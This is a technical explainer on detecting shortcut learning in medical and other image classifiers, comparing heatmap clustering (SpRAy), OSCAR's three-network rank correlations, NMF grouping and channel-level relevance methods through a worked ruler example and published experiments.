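The same holds for values other than 0.6. In this example, the similarity between the maps of two ruler images is always the square of the similarity between the maps of a ruler image and a clean one (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. If the ruler gets 0.2 of the relevance, the similarity is 0.80 between two ruler images and 0.89 between a ruler image and a clean one. If it gets 0.9, these fall to 0.003 and 0.06. The maps of the ruler images therefore resemble each other less as the network relies more on the ruler.

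The ruler images are easier to spot in this example than in practice, because all the clean maps are identical and the ruler images stand out as outliers. Real lesions differ in place, size and shape, so the clean maps scatter too.

The failure also depends on the number of images. With 6,000 ruler images, each cell would hold about 100, and these would be each other's nearest neighbours. SpRAy would then find 60 clusters, one for each position, and the analyst would have to notice that they all show a ruler. Real rulers also vary in angle and visible length, so covering every combination would take far more images than most medical collections have.

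### What shrinking and blurring repair

Step 2 of SpRAy already makes the comparison less sensitive to small movements by shrinking the heatmaps. If a ruler moves by a few pixels but stays in the same cell of the 20 by 20 grid, the shrunken map hardly changes. With larger cells, the ruler could move further without changing the map much.

Suppose an analyst shrinks the maps from the example to 2 by 2 cells, so that each quarter combines one lesion cell with 15 outer cells. A ruler image then has 0.7 in the quarter with the ruler and 0.1 in each of the others, and a clean image has 0.25 in all four. Two ruler images have a similarity of 1 if their rulers are in the same quarter, which happens 25% of the time, and 0.31 otherwise. A ruler image and a clean image have a similarity of 0.69. The ruler images therefore form four clusters instead of none.

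However, maps this coarse no longer show what lies within each quarter. If a clean image has its lesion in the upper left instead of the middle, all its relevance falls in that quarter, and its similarity to an image with a ruler in the upper left is 0.97. The two would end up in the same cluster even though the network classified one by the lesion and the other mainly by the ruler. With a single cell, every map would be the number 1, so all the maps would be identical.

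Blurring has a similar effect because it spreads each cell's relevance over its neighbours. If each cell spreads over a 3 by 3 block, two rulers overlap when they are no more than two cells apart in either direction. Rulers on opposite sides of the lesion still do not overlap, and a blur wide enough to join them would also merge them with the lesion.

Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50. This suggests that grid size matters little for artefacts such as the tag and the padding, which lie in the same area at any resolution. It doesn't show that coarse grids make artefacts that move across the whole image detectable.

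### Rulers and microscope borders

Pahde and colleagues observed the difference on real skin images. They inserted a black circle, imitating the view through a microscope, into some of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a ResNet50, a convolutional network, on the collection. They then computed LRP heatmaps for the melanoma images, calculated the cosine distance between every pair, and plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together.

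The images with a black border around the lesion formed a separate cluster, but the images with rulers did not. Pahde and colleagues highlighted a group of ruler images, which they had identified by running SpRAy on the network's internal features, and found them scattered over the entire plot. They conclude that the ruler is too complex to detect in pixel space. More generally, they describe SpRAy on pixel heatmaps as "limited to well-localized biases that result in high relevance in similar spatial locations".

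This is the most direct evidence that clustering pixel heatmaps misses a moving artefact, and it matches the worked example. But it does not isolate movement as the cause. Rulers also vary in angle, length and markings, while the border is always a dark ring, and an inserted ring is probably more uniform than a natural one. The researchers also judged the scatter by eye, from a plot that compresses a large table of distances into two dimensions. A stricter test would be to insert the same ruler in a fixed place in one run and in random places in another, then compare how well the clusters match the images that contain it.

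### A fixed position is not always enough

Delzer and Bender show that SpRAy can also fail when an artefact stays in place. They trained networks to recognise smiling faces and put a watermark in the lower right corner of every picture. The watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others. The networks relied heavily on the watermark, and it showed clearly in the heatmaps. The researchers then tried to use SpRAy to find the pictures with the bold watermark. They used relevance from one of the last layers instead of pixel heatmaps because it worked better.

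Among the 500 faces that were not smiling, 10 had a bold watermark. SpRAy singled out 30 faces, but only 6 of them had the watermark. In a second version of the data, half of the faces that were not smiling had the bold watermark, and SpRAy produced no usable clusters. It worked much better on a diffuse shortcut, the brightness of the background in simple artificial images, where nearly all the labels were correct.

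Although the researchers knew what they were looking for, they needed many attempts with different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and clustering algorithms. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they outlined the clusters by hand in two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not know about the shortcut could have reached the same result.

The test was harsh because the rare groups had only 10 pictures each and the watermark varied continuously from faint to bold instead of being present or absent. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy depends less on how clear individual heatmaps look than on whether the relevance patterns are consistent within a group and different between groups. When an artefact moves, its patterns are inconsistent in pixel space, even if each heatmap marks it clearly. If the artefact is also rare, as ink is in the skin images, SpRAy has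 both inconsistent patterns and few examples to work with.

### Can the maps be made comparable?

If an artefact's position varies because the subjects lie differently in the frame, aligning the images can help. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 brain scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. They warped every scan to a standard brain, so that each point in the image matches roughly the same anatomy in everyone. They then trained networks with and without skull-stripping, a common step that deletes everything outside the brain.

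Skull-stripping raised the accuracy from 71% to 82%. When the researchers reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the tissue's texture, the accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. The averaged heatmaps highlighted the contour of the brain, where the stripping had created a sharp edge. The contour was visible in the average because the alignment had put it in nearly the same place in each scan.

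*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies the same idea to SpRAy by warping the heatmaps to the standard brain before clustering them. But alignment helps only with artefacts that are tied to the anatomy, such as pacemakers, so it does not help with rulers.

Another option is to remove the position from each map before combining them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a different purpose, to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. Their photographs came with boxes drawn around the objects. For each image, they divided the average relevance outside the box by the average inside, counting only pixels with positive relevance. In the 8 by 8 example, with the box around the lesion, this ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for every ruler image, wherever the ruler lies, and 0 for every clean one. Averaging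 these ratios therefore preserves the ruler's signal, which is lost when the maps themselves are averaged.

The ratio requires someone to outline the object in every image, and it does not identify what the network used outside the outline. For example, the Fisher vector classifier had a particularly high ratio for boats because it relied on the water. The ratio also does not detect an artefact inside the outline, such as ink on a lesion.

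The Fourier transform needs no outlines. It describes a map as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. Shifting the whole map changes the phases but not the strengths. *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* (2026) uses this to compare maps of gene activity in tissue, discarding the phases and comparing only the squared strengths. Lapuschkin and colleagues mentioned a Fourier transform of heatmaps only as an idea for later work, and its value for finding shortcuts is untested.

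In the 8 by 8 example, comparing the squared strengths of the waves would put the similarities in the right order. Two ruler images always have a similarity of at least 0.8, while a clean image and one whose ruler does not touch the lesion have a similarity of about 0.7. The ruler images do not reach 1 because the ruler moves relative to the lesion, and the strengths stay exactly the same only if the whole map moves together.

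The gap between 0.8 and 0.7 is small even in this tidy example, and real rulers also appear at different angles, which changes the strengths. Averaging over all directions, as the gene study does, removes the effect of rotation but also discards more information about shape. The result mainly describes how large the marked areas are and how sharp their edges are. A ruler could then look much like a strand of hair, and a small lesion much like a drop of ink.

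## Can regional maps be grouped so that different positions show up?

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). While SpRAy compares the heatmaps of a single network, OSCAR compares those of three to separate the relevance that belongs to a shortcut from the relevance that belongs to the task. A successor from August 2026 groups the resulting maps, so a shortcut with several typical positions can appear as several groups.

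### Three networks and a ranking

OSCAR tests whether a network relies on an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as the patient's sex or, in principle, the presence of a ruler. It needs three networks:

- the audited network, whose training data may link the attribute to the label;
- a balanced reference, which learns the same task from data in which the attribute is about equally common for every label;
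- an attribute predictor, which learns from the balanced data to predict the attribute instead of the label.

For each network, the analyst computes a heatmap for every test image, divides it into $n$ regions and averages the relevance in each region. The analyst then ranks the regions of each heatmap from 1 (most relevant) to $n$ and takes each region's median rank over all test images. These $n$ medians form the network's profile. Ranks make heatmaps with different scales comparable, but they don't show how much more relevant the top region was than the others.

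If the audited network relies on the attribute, its profile should resemble the attribute predictor's more than the task alone would explain. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict both profiles from that of the balanced reference, and keeps only the residuals, meaning the part that the reference does not explain. With $e_r$ as the audited network's residual in region $r$ and $f_r$ as the attribute predictor's, the partial correlation is

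$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_r f_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r f_r^2}}$$

To see where the agreement comes from, the analyst divides each residual by its standard deviation over the regions and multiplies the two results:

$$\mathrm{RCS}(r) = \frac{e_r}{\sigma_e}\cdot\frac{f_r}{\sigma_f}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_r \mathrm{RCS}(r)$$

These region contribution scores form a map that adds up to the correlation, apart from the factor $n-1$.

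Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces (hair colour, with gender as the attribute), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs, with sex as the attribute) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease, again with sex). In the biased training sets for faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 images went against the correlation between attribute and label. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As the researchers added more of these images, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. A measure of reliance should fall when the network has less reason to rely on the attribute. However, a simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the balanced face network almost as well as from those of the biased one (AUROC 0.972 and 0.982), so a network can encode an attribute without relying on it.

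The researchers also used the maps to correct networks, weakening internal features in regions the maps linked to gender and strengthening those in regions linked to the task. For one face network, accuracy in the worst-served subgroup rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For the X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one architecture and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with another. Achara and colleagues suggest that the correction helped less on the X-rays because the fluid has no fixed location.

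### Where the fixed position enters

OSCAR assumes that region 17 of one image corresponds to region 17 of the next. This is obvious when the regions are grid cells. The researchers also tried superpixels, which are irregular regions that follow the edges in a picture, but they computed these once from the average edges of all test images. Like grid cells, these superpixels therefore stay in place when a ruler's position changes from one image to the next.

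The assumption is more plausible for brain scans, where this line of work began. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, had difficulty finding a common pattern in the heatmaps of networks that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, so they warped the maps to a standard brain atlas, ranked the regions in each scan and averaged the ranks. They then subtracted the average ranks of a network trained on balanced data from those of a network trained on biased data and from those of a network that predicted sex or race, and correlated the two sets of differences. For sex, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85. But subtracting the same ranks from both sets can itself produce a correlation, and a test that allowed for this found significant results in only three of the six comparisons.

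The 8 by 8 example shows what happens to a ruler. Consider only the images with a ruler. In each of them, the audited network gives the ruler rank 1. The lesion cells share ranks 2 to 5, for an average of 3.5, and the other 59 cells share ranks 6 to 64, for an average of 35. Suppose that the attribute predictor uses only the ruler and the balanced reference uses only the lesion. If the ruler always lies in the same cell, the median ranks are:

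| Cells | Audited network | Attribute predictor | Balanced reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's cell | 1 | 1 | 34.5 |
| Four lesion cells | 3.5 | 33 | 2.5 |
| Other 59 cells | 35 | 33 | 34.5 |

The reference accounts for the lesion's high rank but not the ruler's, so both sets of residuals are large at the ruler. Their correlation is exactly 1, and the ruler's cell contributes 98% of it.

If the ruler moves at random, it still ranks first in every image. But any given outer cell has rank 1 in only one image out of 60 and rank 35 in the others, so its median rank is 35 and the first row of the table disappears. The audited network's profile then has one value for the lesion and another for everything else, like the reference's profile, so the regression fits it exactly. All the residuals are zero, which leaves nothing to correlate. With real heatmaps the residuals would not be exactly zero,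 but they would contain little information about the ruler.

Achara and colleagues also tried the mean rank instead of the median. In the example, every outer cell then averages 34.4, so the mean doesn't reveal a moving ruler either. It does work better for rare artefacts that stay in place. A fixed ruler in a fifth of the images would have a median rank of 34.5, as in clean images, but a mean rank of 27.8. OSCAR's test sets are balanced, so about half the images have the suspected attribute. But if that attribute is the hospital, and only some of its images carry a marker, the median can miss the marker.

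Spread-out maps are also hard to interpret. The X-ray maps had no clear centre, and the researchers concluded that the network probably relied on a diffuse feature, such as the shadow of breast tissue. This is plausible for predicting sex, but pooled profiles would also show no clear centre if a small artefact appeared in a different place in each image. Pooled profiles are therefore not a reliable way to distinguish a diffuse shortcut from one that changes position.

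### One map for each image

Because pooling can hide shortcuts that move, Achara and colleagues leave it out in their 2026 paper and compare the three networks on one image at a time. For an image $x$, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the lists of regional ranks from the audited network, the attribute predictor and the balanced reference. Let $r_{u|w}$ be the part of $u$ that a linear regression on $w$ leaves unexplained. The two scores are

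$$\rho_{sc}(x) = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}), \qquad \rho_{task}(x) = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|v},\, r_{w|v})$$

The shortcut alignment score $\rho_{sc}$ is high if the audited network and the attribute predictor favour the same regions beyond what the reference explains. The task alignment score $\rho_{task}$ is high if the audited network and the reference agree beyond what the attribute predictor explains.

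This removes the need to assume a fixed position, because all three heatmaps come from the same image and the ruler is in the same cell in each. In the 8 by 8 example, each ruler image has the ranks shown in the table, wherever the ruler is, so $\rho_{sc}$ is 1 for every ruler image. Averaging these scores over many images would preserve the signal that the median profile loses.

As in OSCAR, the score can be split by region. With the two residuals in region $i$ standardised to $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$, and with $R$ regions, the contributions are

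$$c_i(x) = z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i(x)$$

Setting negative contributions to zero gives a shortcut map $m^{sc}$ and a task map $m^{task}$ for each image. In the example, a ruler image's shortcut map marks the ruler and its task map marks the lesion. The maps are harder to read in practice, because the product of two residuals is also positive when both are negative, meaning that both networks gave a region less weight than expected. When Achara and colleagues separated the two cases, the regions that both networks weighted more than expected formed recognisable pictures of faces, birds or lungs. The regions that both weighted less than expected were more diffuse or lay along borders. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against treating a positive contribution as proof that a region caused the decision.

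### Sorting the maps into groups

The researchers then sort the images by how similar their maps are. They join the two maps of each image into one list and scale it to sum to 1:

$$q(x) = \frac{[\,m^{sc}(x);\; m^{task}(x)\,]}{\lVert m^{sc}(x)\rVert_1 + \lVert m^{task}(x)\rVert_1}$$

K-means can group the lists by placing each image in exactly one of $K$ groups. The researchers first scale each list to a length of 1. The algorithm then searches for groups whose members lie close to their average.

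The other way is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each list as a sum of a few basic patterns. If the rows of $Q$ are the lists of $N$ images, NMF looks for matrices without negative entries such that

$$Q \approx WH$$

Each of the $K$ rows of $H$ is a pattern, and each row of $W$ gives the amounts of the patterns in one image. The researchers measure the error of this approximation by the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence. After scaling every pattern to sum to 1 and adjusting $W$ to match, they turn the amounts into membership shares and use these to average the maps:

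$$\pi_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}}{\sum_{k'} W_{ik'}}, \qquad \bar q_k = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{ik}\, q(x_i)}{\sum_i \pi_{ik}}$$

An image can therefore belong 70% to one group and 30% to another. For each group, an auditor inspects the average map $\bar q_k$ and the images that belong most strongly to the group.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets. CelebA (faces) and CheXpert (chest X-rays) had the same tasks and attributes as in the OSCAR paper. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the attribute was the background. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples, and the attribute was the medical centre. For ISIC 2019, the task was to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and the attribute was whether an image came from HAM10000 or another collection. The audited networks were trained on data with a strong artificial correlation. In ISIC 2019, for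 example, 4,000 training images followed the correlation and 1,000 went against it.

The researchers used ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into square patches and relates them to each other. They computed the heatmaps with LRP and a version of it for transformers. In the main experiments, they used a grid of 56 by 56 cells and sorted the maps into 8 groups with NMF.

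They measure harm by the largest performance gap (LPG), the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup accuracy, where a subgroup is a combination of label and attribute. The LPG was 24 to 42 percentage points for the audited networks and 3 to 28 points for the balanced references. The 28-point gap came from the ResNet50 reference on the tissue samples, where the audited network had a gap of 40 points, so that reference was hardly free of shortcuts.

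Some of the groups were easy to interpret. In one face group, the transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, as one would expect from a network whose training data linked blond hair to women. The shortcut map was strongest in the lower part of the image, and the task map was strongest around the hair. The researchers chose to display the two groups with the highest error rates out of eight, so this example is not typical of all the groups.

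### Finding the errors

To test whether the groups help an auditor choose which images to inspect, the researchers formed them from half of the test images and calculated an error rate $\varepsilon_k$ for each group. Every image in the other half then received a risk score, the average of these error rates weighted by its membership shares:

$$s(x_j) = \sum_k \pi_{jk}\, \varepsilon_k$$

They inspected the 20% of images with the highest scores. A random choice would contain about 20% of the errors. The table compares the groups with a much simpler method that picks the images with the lowest task alignment score:

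| Dataset | ViT: groups | ViT: low task score | ResNet50: groups | ResNet50: low task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| CheXpert | 57.1% | 60.8% | 40.2% | 43.0% |
| Waterbirds | 48.1% | 46.2% | 73.8% | 79.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4% | 55.3% | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| ISIC 2019 | 40.2% | 44.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

The groups did better than chance in every case, but the task score alone did better than the groups in nine of ten. It also doesn't require labelling half of the test set to estimate error rates. This is encouraging for moving artefacts, because the score compares networks within one image and doesn't depend on where the artefact lies. But it shows only that the audited network departs from the reference, not why. The shortcut alignment score, which should point to the attribute, was much worse at finding errors. The fifth of images it ranked riskiest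 contained between 17.1% and 36.7% of the errors.

A further comparison makes it doubtful that the groups find errors because they identify shortcuts. The researchers also built maps from the negative contributions, which mark where two networks disagree after the regression, and grouped those. These groups found more errors than the original ones in seven of ten cases. NMF appears to pick up differences between the networks that predict mistakes, whether or not those differences match the suspected attribute.

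The selection also depends on the training run. When the researchers retrained the networks, only 26% to 53% of the images in the riskiest fifth were the same. But the patterns were stable when the researchers retrained only the reference or the attribute predictor.

### Masking and rescaling the regions

If the shortcut maps mark what a network wrongly relies on, hiding those regions should reduce the gap between subgroups. Achara and colleagues covered the 32 most important cells of a 16 by 16 grid, avoiding cells that were also important for the task where possible. Hiding cells chosen from the group maps reduced the LPG in only three of ten cases: both architectures on the X-rays and the transformer on ISIC 2019. It increased the gap in the other seven, by up to 9.7 points for ResNet50 on the tissue samples.

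Covering the task regions had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy in all ten cases, by up to 26.5 points. The task maps therefore mark something the networks rely on, while the evidence for the shortcut maps is mixed. Masking itself can also disturb a network. For ResNet50 on ISIC 2019, covering random cells increased the gap by about 15 points, more than covering either the shortcut or the task regions did.

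The researchers had more success when they left the image alone and rescaled the network's internal features. They removed from each map the part that overlaps with the other. With both maps first scaled to a length of 1, and negative values set to zero, this gives

$$s = \left[\hat m^{sc} - \langle \hat m^{sc}, \hat m^{task}\rangle\, \hat m^{task}\right]_+, \qquad t = \left[\hat m^{task} - \langle \hat m^{task}, \hat m^{sc}\rangle\, \hat m^{sc}\right]_+$$

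They then scaled $s$ and $t$ so that the largest value of each was 1, and multiplied the features at position $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = \max(1 - s_i,\, 0)\,(1 + t_i)$$

A factor of 0 removes the features at a position, and a factor of 2 doubles them. After this first step, the researchers recomputed the maps and weakened the remaining shortcut regions, repeating this until they had made five interventions in total. With the group maps, the LPG changed as follows, in percentage points:

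| Dataset | ViT: gap before | ViT: reduction | ResNet50: gap before | ResNet50: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.7 | 9.8 | 27.6 | 11.3 |
| CheXpert | 36.9 | 20.3 | 41.4 | −6.2 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 17.7 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 31.6 | 6.6 | 39.8 | 1.8 |
| ISIC 2019 | 38.2 | 6.5 | 25.0 | −0.9 |

For the transformer, the gap shrank on all five datasets, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the X-rays and rose on the other datasets. More than half of the gap remained on every dataset except the X-rays. For ResNet50, the gap grew on two datasets. The transformer's smallest reductions were on the tissue samples and skin images, where the attribute is the source of the image. Achara and colleagues note that staining, colour and resolution can reveal the source anywhere in the image, so weakening particular regions may not hide it.

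The experiment also tested whether pooling over the whole dataset loses information. After a single intervention, the group maps reduced the gap more than a pooled map in all ten cases, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. For the transformer on the X-rays, the group maps reduced the gap by 12.8 points and the pooled map by 5.4. Maps from individual images, which make no assumption about position, usually did worse than the group maps, perhaps because they are noisier.

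### A group for every place

Grouping the maps can reveal a shortcut that appears in a few typical positions. If a marker lies in one of four corners, four groups can each show one corner, whereas a pooled map would show a weak trace in all four. But the method still compares cell $i$ of one map with cell $i$ of the next, so a ruler that can lie anywhere would need a group for every position.

In the 8 by 8 example, two images with the ruler in the same cell have identical joint maps (cosine similarity 1). If the rulers lie in different cells, the similarity is 0.19, however far apart the cells are. With 60 equally common positions and 8 groups, every way of dividing up the positions is equally good by the K-means criterion. K-means might put seven or eight positions in each group, or give seven positions a group each and put the other 53 together. Either way, most of the ruler images end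 up in groups whose average map spreads the ruler over several cells.

The finer grid in the real experiments does not solve this. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, so a 20 by 20 pixel artefact covers about 25 cells, and artefacts in neighbouring positions overlap. But a 224 by 224 pixel image still has room for 121 positions that don't overlap. If half of 1,000 test images contained the artefact, each position would have about four images. Using more than 8 groups did not noticeably improve the search for errors, but none of the five attributes was an artefact that moves freely.

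Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the grid suits roughly aligned images, such as faces and X-rays, and may suit birds, tissue and skin lesions less well. They did not test how much alignment matters. ISIC 2019 contains rulers and ink, but the suspected attribute in the experiment was the source collection. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the groups would reveal rulers or ink. A direct test would use the presence of a ruler as the attribute, then compare rulers in fixed and random positions.

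Such a test, like any audit of this kind, would need ruler labels to train the attribute predictor and balance the data for the reference. The researchers suggest first using other methods to find subsets with many errors, then testing candidate attributes one at a time. Once an auditor has the labels, however, a large accuracy gap on a balanced test set is already a strong sign that the network relies on the artefact, wherever it lies. The maps mainly add information about which part of the image the network used.

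The grouping itself could be made less dependent on position. *Deep Sprite-based Image Models* (2026) describes the same problem with K-means on whole images and points to clustering methods that allow for shifts and other transformations. Ordinary NMF finds a common part only if it is in exactly the same position in each image, and adding more patterns makes the solution unstable. Barbarino (2016), in *Permutation NMF*, adapted the method so that each pattern has both an amount and a shift for every image. One ruler pattern that moves and one lesion pattern that stays in place could then describe all 60 kinds of ruler image in the example.

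Barbarino tried this on simple hand-made images, not on heatmaps. The method allows each pattern only one shift per image, because otherwise a single pixel copied to many places could reproduce any picture and explain nothing. It also does not account for rotation, so rulers at different angles would still need separate patterns.

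## Does it help to compare which features the model used instead of where?

To compare two pixel or regional heatmaps, an analyst has to line them up, which is hard when a ruler can lie anywhere. The analyst can instead compare which channels the network used. A channel that responds to tick marks does so wherever the ruler lies, so two images with rulers in opposite corners can still show similar channel use.

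### From positions to channels

LRP already produces the necessary numbers. On its way from the output to the pixels, it assigns relevance to every channel in every layer, at each position of that layer's grid. This is called latent relevance. For *n* images and a layer with *m* channels on a grid of height *h* and width *w*, it forms an array of *n* × *m* × *h* × *w* numbers. Spatial pooling then leaves one number per channel:

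$$R \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times m \times h \times w} \;\longrightarrow\; \bar R \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times m}, \qquad \bar R_{ic} = \sum_{y,x} R_{icyx} \quad\text{or}\quad \max_{y,x} R_{icyx}$$

In a ResNet50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer after the third of the four main blocks has 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 200,704 numbers per image. Pooling reduces these to 1,024 numbers, one per channel, and discards the ruler's position.

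Suppose the network in the 8 by 8 example has one channel for rulers and one for lesions, and the analyst adds up the relevance in each. A ruler image then has 0.6 in the ruler channel and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 in the lesion channel, wherever the ruler lies. A clean image has 0 in the ruler channel and 1 in the lesion channel. Two ruler images therefore have a similarity of exactly 1, while a ruler image and a clean one have a similarity of 0.4/√(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.55.

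| Pair of images | Pixel heatmaps | Pooled channels |
|---|---|---|
| Two with a ruler in different cells | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| One with a ruler, one clean | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Two clean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 40 ruler images and 160 clean ones, the nearest neighbours of every ruler image are now other ruler images, so SpRAy would find them as a group. Stronger reliance on the ruler makes the group easier to find, whereas it scattered the pixel heatmaps. The similarity between a ruler image and a clean one falls from 0.97 when the ruler gets 0.2 of the relevance to 0.11 when it gets 0.9, while the similarity between two ruler images stays at 1.

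The type of pooling also affects the similarity. With the maximum instead of the sum, a ruler image has the values 0.6 and 0.1 and a clean one has 0 and 0.25, so their similarity falls to 0.16. But the maximum separates them this well only because the ruler's relevance sits in a single cell. If it were spread over six cells with 0.1 each, the sums would stay the same, but the maximum in the ruler channel would drop to 0.1 and the similarity would rise to 0.71.

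According to Pahde and colleagues, Anders and colleagues, who first applied SpRAy to latent relevance, clustered the full arrays of channels, height and width without pooling them. These arrays retain coarse information about position. In the example, separating the channels without pooling them leaves the similarity between two ruler images at 0.10, because their rulers occupy different cells of the ruler channel.

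Separating the channels does help in deeper layers, where the grids are coarser. On a 2 by 2 grid, the ruler images form four clusters, one for each quarter of the image, as they did when the analyst shrank the pixel heatmaps. But in the shrunken heatmaps, a ruler in the upper left was also nearly indistinguishable from a lesion in the upper left (similarity 0.97). With separate channels for rulers and lesions, that similarity is only 0.16.

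### The ruler images form a cluster

Pahde and colleagues tried this on the skin images, where those with rulers had been scattered across the plot of pixel heatmaps. Using the same ResNet50, they computed the latent relevance of the melanoma images after the third block and kept only the maximum of each channel's grid. The images with rulers now formed their own cluster, and so did those with the inserted microscope border. The border cluster was more varied than the one in pixel space. In a further analysis, the inserted borders and another type of black circle formed separate clusters.

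Pahde and colleagues also found clusters of images with other artefacts that change position. Among ordinary moles, one cluster had band-aids. Among benign keratoses, which are harmless skin growths, one had ink marks and another had light reflections. In chest X-rays, a VGG16 network produced a cluster of images with pacemakers.

The comparison with pixel space favors the latent space, though, because the researchers picked the ruler images from the latent plot. Those images are bound to lie close together there, but not in pixel space. A fairer comparison would label the ruler images independently of the plot and report what share of them falls into one cluster in each space. The experiment also switched from pixels to channels and pooled over positions at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

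Anders and colleagues used their score to compare how clearly a category's clusters separate at several layers of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. For laptops and mountain bikes, the clusters separated best in the input heatmaps. The most distinct laptop cluster showed the same computer from the same angle on a white background, and the most distinct mountain bike cluster shared a grey border and a watermark. Swimming trunks separated best at the fourth layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, looked like a shortcut.

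This fits the idea that fixed layouts stand out in pixel space and more variable features stand out deeper in the network, but three example categories are too few to establish it. The swimming trunks example also shows why an analyst has to look beyond the most distinct cluster. Pahde and colleagues note that an unusual cluster may reflect a medically valid but rarely needed way to diagnose a condition.

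### Why relevance and not just activation

An analyst could also pool and cluster the channels' activations, which indicate how strongly each channel responds, whether or not the response affects the decision. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) plotted the last-layer activations of networks trained on ISIC skin images. Images with a coloured patch tended to be separated from those without one, even though the position of the patches varies. In a ResNet18, benign images with patches and benign images without them formed separate groups.

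Such groups show that the network detects the patch, but not that it relies on the patch. Here there is separate evidence of reliance. When Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant test images, the ResNet18 classified only 37% of them as malignant, compared with 57% without patches.

Activations can also fail to reveal an artefact. Anders and colleagues added a small patch in a fixed place to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They found the direction in which the aeroplane pictures' activations varied most, and scored each picture by how far it lay from the average in that direction. This identified the patched pictures hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC just above 0.5.

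The same score worked perfectly (AUROC 1.0) against a deliberate attack, in which the researchers put the patch on pictures from all categories and labelled them as aeroplanes. This attack is easier to detect because a frog among aeroplanes stands out even without the patch, while an aeroplane with a small patch still looks like an aeroplane. The researchers took this as a reason to use relevance, but they did not run SpRAy on the same network, so the test does not show that relevance would have done better.

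### When the shortcut is too common to stand out

Looking for small, distant clusters assumes that the shortcut is rare. Pahde and colleagues tested a common one in heart recordings (ECGs). They inserted a constant signal into the first second of one channel in half of the cases of a thickened heart muscle. The altered recordings formed a coherent group in the plot, but it was too large to count as an outlier.

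A method called Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX) is better suited to this case. As Pahde and colleagues describe it, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to the max-pooled relevances of one category. The model treats the list of relevances $\bar r$ of each image as a draw from one of *K* bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(\bar r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, \mathcal{N}(\bar r;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

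Here $\lambda_k$ is the share of images in cloud *k*, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread. Each centre is a prototype that shows how much a typical decision of that kind relies on each channel. With sum pooling, the 8 by 8 example would have one prototype with 0.6 for the ruler and 0.4 for the lesion, and another with 0 for the ruler and 1 for the lesion. The analyst inspects both, so it doesn't matter if most images contain a ruler.

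In the heart recordings, one prototype covered half of the test cases, exactly the share that contained the inserted signal. In this prototype, two channels that responded to the signal had high relevance. PCX also helped with a real artefact in HyperKvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract. Insertion tubes appear mainly in pictures without disease. The pictures with tubes formed a coherent cluster that did not stand out from the rest, but PCX found a prototype whose typical pictures all showed a tube.

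PCX was less successful with the pacemakers, which SpRAy had found as an outlier cluster. Every prototype for an enlarged heart gave high relevance to one channel that seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects, and no single prototype represented the pacemakers. For a vision transformer trained on the digestive-tract pictures, the prototypes differed only in medically valid features. It therefore makes sense to try both methods when the shortcut isn't known in advance.

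### Sorting the channels instead of the images

The table of pooled relevances has one row per image and one column per channel. SpRAy and PCX compare the rows, but an analyst can also compare the columns. Two channels are similar if the network uses them for the same images. Pahde and colleagues compute the cosine distance between every pair of columns, which gives an *m* × *m* table, and plot the channels in two dimensions. They then look for channels that lie apart from the rest and check which images make those channels most relevant.

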